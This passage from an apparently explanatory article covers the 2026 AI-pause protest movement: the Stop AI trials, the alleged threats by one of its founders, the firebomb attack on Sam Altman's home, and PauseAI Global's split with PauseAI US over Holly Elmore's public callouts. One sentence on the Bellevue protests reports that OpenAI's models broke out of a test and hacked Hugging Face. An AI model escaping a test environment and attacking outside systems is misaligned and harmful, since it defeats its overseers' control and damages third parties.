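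Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California, defendants who use it must generally show that they faced an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative. The second condition was difficult for Kaufmyn to meet, because the police had offered her a lawful place to protest a few feet away. She could reply that protesting on the pavement would not have stopped OpenAI, but the same was true of chaining the doors of an empty building.

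Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who signed the 2023 open letter, testified for her as an expert witness. The jury still convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the conviction for interfering with a business because of free-speech concerns.

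Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence, of which she would serve seven days from 14 August 2026. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and either pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Democracy Now! broadcast an interview with her from jail and described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. The trial drew less attention than the group had hoped, and only one news outlet came to its press conference on the opening day. Kaufmyn said the group was turning from the companies to San Francisco's elected supervisors, which brings its tactics closer to those of PauseAI US.

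### Kirchner's disappearance

Kirchner never stood trial with her. In November 2025 he allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another Stop AI leader, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI said the incident made its members fear that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group warned the authorities and the companies.

On 21 November Kirchner was due to speak at a press conference outside the courthouse at 8 a.m., according to a press release that Techdirt found. He missed a court hearing that day, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place, but no attack followed. Nobody had found Kirchner by July 2026, and at the opening of her trial Kaufmyn turned to the livestream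 camera and begged him to get in touch.

The threats remain allegations, and Stop AI deserves credit for reporting one of its own founders. Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025. However, Reichstadter appeared with Kaufmyn before her trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as still affiliated with the group.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked Altman's San Francisco home with a firebomb. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash the glass doors with a chair. He had a manifesto warning that AI would cause humanity's extinction, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Two days after the attack, police arrested two other people over a gunshot near the house, but it was unclear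 whether Altman was the target. Altman published a family photograph, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker, as KQED's *Man who attacked Sam Altman's house threatened to kill other tech CEOs* reported.

The suspect had used online spaces run by both PauseAI Global and Stop AI. PauseAI Global's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* said that he had joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had held no role, attended no events and joined no campaigns. PauseAI Global banned him after the attack. A moderator started deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when the organisation realised that investigators might need them. Goldman quotes one message, from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time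 to actually act."

Several months before the attack, he had also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says that somebody answered with a firm yes and that he posted nothing more. Elmore pointed out that PauseAI US organises its volunteers through separate channels, and said she had no reason to think he had been much involved with her group.

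These accounts come from organisations with an interest in distancing themselves from him. Still, 34 messages in two years is about one every three weeks, which is light use of a chat server. There is no public evidence that anyone in either group encouraged him.

### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks the groups can bear responsibility without encouraging violence. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers who are looking for a purpose. She cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence in the film, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom".

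Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that people too easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want to regulate or pause it. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring them is more dangerous. He pointed to the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who, he said, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machinery. PauseAI Global similarly argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint.

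Lubrano's distinction shows that the organisations don't want violence, but it doesn't fully answer Weiss-Blatt's claim about how a message can affect a few unstable listeners, who need not belong to any organisation. The manifesto gives her claim some support, since its author had clearly absorbed the warning about extinction. Kaufmyn's explanation of her blockade shows how the reasoning can start. KQED quoted her as saying that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asking what anyone else who believed that would do. She sat down in front of a door, but someone else with the same belief could turn to violence.

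However, Weiss-Blatt's charge proves less about activists than she suggests. Amodei signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Altman has said that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". A frightened young man could have learned that AI might kill everyone from the heads of the companies he hated. Two alleged cases also can't show whether the groups make violence more likely or whether people already drawn to violence seek them out. The groups can control how they respond, and in these cases moderators issued a warning, forum staff refused to allow talk of violence, and activists reported a colleague.

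### The wider protests of 2026

The separate campaign Stop the AI Race held a protest in San Francisco in March 2026, which members of Stop AI joined. The turnout is unclear. By the summer, many people with other complaints had joined the opposition to AI. In August, activists in more than 20 states held "Dump Big Tech" protests, many of them against data centres. Some protesters in Bellevue, Washington, dressed as rogue AI agents to mock OpenAI, whose models had broken out of a test the month before and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That week, police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, D.C., according to GeekWire's *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*.

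The broadest action came on 20 October, when people in 50 American cities and college campuses joined a walkout to "freeze" AI. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national labour unions, organised it two months after launching. The protesters demanded a pause in development so that the public and Congress could set rules, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Like the Sanders bill, this demand is weaker than Elmore's, because new federal rules could end the freeze. Signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers" suggest that some protesters cared more about other harms than about extinction.

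About two dozen people came to the walkout's rally at OpenAI's San Francisco office, roughly as many as Elmore drew to her first protest in 2023. If turnout was similar at the other sites, about 1,200 people took part nationwide, though campuses may have drawn more. An organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke at the San Francisco rally, and the walkout's published list of partners includes that campaign but not PauseAI US. Individual PauseAI US volunteers may have gone, but nothing indicates that the group took part as an organisation.

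## Why PauseAI Global disowned the US leadership

Around the end of August 2026, Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, emailed supporters that his organisation "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The two groups disagreed over how Elmore talks about people who work at AI companies, and about people in AI safety who stay on good terms with them. Both groups still wanted much the same treaty.

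### One name, two organisations

PauseAI Global coordinates a federation of national chapters. Its organising director manages the chapters' directors, according to PauseAI Global's account of its structure, and at least one chapter has relied on its money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, its funding from PauseAI Global would run out at the end of June 2026. PauseAI Global had no such control over Elmore, whose group is a separate legal entity and raises its own money, so it could publicly withdraw its support but couldn't replace her.

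To outsiders, PauseAI Global and PauseAI US looked like one organisation. PauseAI Global's history of its protests includes the February 2024 gathering outside OpenAI, which Elmore organised. The same page gives PauseAI US as an example of the national organisations that run their own campaigns "while we coordinate globally". Yet Matilda da Rui and Fournes said in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that their case for PauseAI did not cover PauseAI US. One reader replied that the public doesn't separate the groups that way, and that whatever one does reflects on the other. Another thought PauseAI Global should say much more about its history with PauseAI US while it was asking for donations. After the break, someone recalled hesitating to join PauseAI UK because they had assumed that PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach.

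### PauseAI Global's approach

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a large social movement would make attempts to govern AI much more likely to succeed, and that people worried about AI have badly neglected building one. Fournes is a former machine learning engineer who led the French chapter. Its protests led to about 30 articles in the French press, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*.

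In Britain the campaign has focused on Google DeepMind. In June 2025 PauseAI protested outside the company's London office, accusing it of breaking its safety commitments, and PauseAI Global has published a letter from British parliamentarians urging Demis Hassabis to honour them. A march in London followed in February 2026. PauseAI Global has advertised a London protest, probably this one, as the largest AI safety protest ever. Its pages give the turnout as both "more than 300" and about 500.

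The difference matters because the British chapter treats rising turnout as evidence that a mass movement is possible. It reports that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a crowd would take about five months to grow from 300 to 500, so using one figure rather than the other for a single march could noticeably change the reported trend.

The chapter explains the growth by saying that concern about AI follows a bell curve and that people act once their concern passes some threshold. If only the most worried few have passed it, a small rise in everyone's concern could multiply the number who act. That is plausible, but better organising or a busy month of AI news could also explain the growth, and a handful of protests is too few to tell which did.

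None of this conflicts with what Elmore wants. In September 2025 PauseAI Global even dropped the word "temporary" from its public demand for a pause, while saying its position had not changed. Elmore and Fournes disagree about who can still be persuaded. Fournes wrote in his email that the AI safety community was beginning to change its mind and would back a pause if activists showed it was viable. He wanted to make it easy for people to change their minds. Elmore has largely given up on persuading that community.

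### Elmore on working at AI companies

Elmore explained her reasons to Liron Shapira, a PauseAI US member who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, in the episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She said the effective altruists and other early AI safety researchers wanted to solve the problem themselves, with a technical method for making AI behave well. She thinks no such method can work unless governments control how companies use it. Most of the technical work now happens inside AI companies or depends on their permission to study the models. She compares AI development to a speeding train with no brakes, and doesn't trust anyone who is reluctant to stop it first.

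Elmore also expressed personal disappointment with effective altruism, writing in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* in June 2025, "I'm like a spurned lover who can't believe the love wasn't real."

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore's public reply was "Sellout", and she later told Shapira that nobody who takes safety seriously can work for Anthropic. *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a forum post, argues against such moves on practical grounds, saying that one idealist cannot change a company of a thousand people that owes duties to its investors, but can be changed by it. In April 2025 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the post's advice was at least overstated, and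 probably harmful if taken literally.

Elmore applies the same standard to people outside the companies. She has written on X that it is wrong to defend AI companies or to have friends with a stake in disempowering humanity. In late June 2026 she published two Substack posts defending "callouts", her term for publicly criticising individuals by name. She argued that the situation is an emergency, that people find polite criticism too easy to ignore, and that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She also said that callouts bring in donations and recruits. PauseAI US could test this by comparing donations and sign-ups before and after each callout.

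The second post is hard to reconcile with the hope of changing minds, because it describes everyone she has called out as having "already made a conscious deal with the devil". If that is true, her criticism is more likely to influence people who are still deciding whether to take a job.

Shapira agrees with many of Elmore's criticisms but objected to how she treats Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has questioned how a pause would work and who joined OpenAI in 2026. In a clip from April, Ball discussed a choice between a "usurpation of power" by the AI community and the US government taking over the world, and sided with the AI community. Elmore called him a traitor. Shapira thought Ball might only have meant that private companies do some things better than governments, but Elmore had at least based her charge on words that anyone could check.

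She had also said that Anthropic was Ball's first choice and that he had failed to get a job there. Shapira pointed out that she didn't know this. She answered, "I'm down to speculate more than you're supposed to in debate," and said she was trying to get at what Ball privately knew about himself. She rejected Shapira's argument that people deserve the benefit of the doubt in public, saying, "The benefit of the doubt is what the AI industry depends on."

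That reply is much more convincing when applied to AI models than to people's motives. If a model might be dangerous, waiting for proof could get people killed, so the developer should have to show that it's safe. But Elmore's guess about where Ball had applied for work doesn't make anyone safer.

### Trials for AI developers

Elmore's most disputed proposal concerns what should happen to developers later. In *Holly's basilisk*, she imagines an AI disaster small enough to survive but bad enough to turn the public against the people responsible. She predicts "the Berkeley trials", named after the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Developers might plead that building superintelligence had been legal, but she replies that defendants at Nuremberg said much the same about their crimes. She also expects an "Anthropic Defense", in which employees say that a worse company would have done the same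 without them.

The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that tortures those who didn't help to create it. Elmore thinks some people side with AI companies because they fear being left out of a superintelligent future. She wants them to also fear a future in which "you're going to be tried and you're probably going to jail".

Some readers took this as a call for state violence. They pointed out that the Nuremberg court sentenced people to death for crimes first defined after the war, and that the US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws. A defender of the idea answered that societies use fair trials to avoid violence, and that prosecutors could use existing laws against reckless endangerment. His version would meet the constitutional objection, but it is milder than hers, because she invokes Nuremberg to dismiss the defence that no law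 had yet banned the work.

The threat could also backfire. It gives people a reason to leave AI companies only if leaving protects them, and Elmore offers no leniency in her essay to those who quit or support a pause. An engineer who expects to go to prison after a pause has a reason to fight it. A reader of the essay suggested a better incentive, which is to treat the companies' staff as heroes if they stop soon and demand a tribunal only if a catastrophe comes first.

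### Condemning actions but not character

Fournes set a different limit in his email, writing that PauseAI Global would still point out harmful actions but that "we condemn attacks on people's character". He said such attacks conflicted with the organisation's commitment to nonviolence, and that the movement would not win by vilifying people it wanted to "bring to the table". He also did not want a movement that ran on "personal drama and shaming". He wrote the email less than five months after the attack on Sam Altman's home, after which PauseAI Global had to explain its slight connection with the suspect.

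Some evidence supports the argument about allies, because activists use the work of researchers whom Elmore condemns. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, one campaigner wrote that meetings with politicians "could not work" without technical research to point to. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that protesters at Downing Street demanded stronger controls on AI in September 2026 after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Shapira lists Hubinger among the people Elmore has quarrelled with publicly. Hubinger's warning carries weight with politicians partly because he works at Anthropic. Elmore could reply that he should both warn people and resign.

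The argument about nonviolence is weaker. Several people who dislike Elmore's style found it absurd to liken criticism of someone's character to violence. People need to judge whether an executive is honest before they rely on his promises, and the best evidence is how he has behaved. PauseAI Global does something similar when it accuses DeepMind of breaking its promises, since the point is that the public shouldn't trust the company.

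A commenter on *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* thought it acceptable to tell someone "The work you're doing is evil", but not that they are an evil person. Another suggestion was that organisations report what a company did, while individuals say whom they distrust. An organisation can check whether a company broke a commitment, but it can't speak for all its members about the chief executive. Elmore would find this rule hard to follow, since she has reportedly said that her callouts represent her organisation's views.

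The most serious complaint about Elmore is that some of her accusations are false. One person who works on AI safety described a pattern of harassment in which Elmore psychoanalysed him and compared him to a defender of slavery after he wrote a post that seemed friendly to AI companies. He says the post was a joke, though someone else replied that they hadn't read it as one either. Another person said Elmore had strongly implied that a writer on X was deliberately encouraging violence. Outsiders can't settle these disputes from short accounts by the people involved. Elmore's critics make mistakes too, and one withdrew an accusation after realising that somebody else was responsible.

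Fournes would have had a stronger case if he had objected to unsupported claims about people's motives. That objection would have covered Elmore's guess about Ball's job applications and still left her free to call an executive dishonest when the record showed it. It would also have been easier to defend to people who think anyone who knowingly risks everyone's life deserves moral blame.

PauseAI US does not always use harsh language. It taught its volunteers to approach Congress politely, and *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes the group's messaging as surprisingly reasonable.

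### The radical flank effect

Some of Elmore's defenders think her harshness helps even the people who reject it. Shapira credits her with saying things nobody else dared to say, which makes it easier for others to follow. This would be a case of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members raise or lower support for its moderates.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the aims and tactics of a second group varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants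 supported the moderate group more. It seemed less radical by comparison, so they identified with it more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

The result doesn't easily apply to Elmore. Her aims are close to PauseAI Global's, and her tactics are lawful. The radical tactics in the experiments were property destruction and violence, which are very different from calling a named researcher a sellout. The experiments also measured what ordinary people thought of a group, so they can't show whether a researcher will cooperate with activists after one of them has insulted him.

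The experiment depended on participants seeing two groups and preferring one, but because the groups share a name, someone who has heard only of "PauseAI" has nothing to compare. *The Activist's Dilemma*, a 2020 paper by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, may be a better guide to how that person would react. In its six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme actions, such as blocking roads or vandalising property. In five of the six, they also supported its cause less. The paper did not test personal criticism either, but if harsh words have the same effect, Elmore's would have hurt PauseAI Global for as long as the public confused the two groups. A clear separation could therefore make the contrast with Elmore helpful to PauseAI Global, though only among people who hear about the separation.

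### Money and the name

Some supporters of the break said that large donors disliked PauseAI US and avoided PauseAI Global because of the association. Money was tight, and PauseAI UK had no confirmed funding beyond June 2026. In November Gates wrote that a lack of money can make grassroots groups too cautious to act. One critic of the email similarly suspected that PauseAI Global was anxious not to upset donors and their political allies.

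However, Elmore's conduct may not be the main reason for the shortage. The same critic said the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to fund advocacy of any kind, or anything resembling a call for violence. He said it defined such calls broadly enough to include jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. If so, Elmore could not have secured that money by being more polite. The Future of Life Institute listed its grant to PauseAI US about six months after she called Carlsmith a sellout, so her reputation did not put off every donor. But that grant came before her June posts and the break, and donors may have become more wary since.

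Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote that in PauseAI Global's place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organisation's name to do so. He added that he wasn't endorsing every reason in the email. Elmore had publicly criticised him too, so he was not neutral. Someone else proposed that a donor pay Elmore to give up the PauseAI name and start a group with a more combative name. Neither organisation appears to have changed its name or leader since.

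Fournes said in his email that he looked forward to working with supporters "based in the US", but it is less clear whom American volunteers should now work with. Elmore doesn't appear to have replied publicly. On 5 September she posted a conversation with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, who wants to pause OpenAI but isn't ready to support pausing AI as a whole. She can evidently work with people who don't support her main demand, at least when they share her distrust of the companies.
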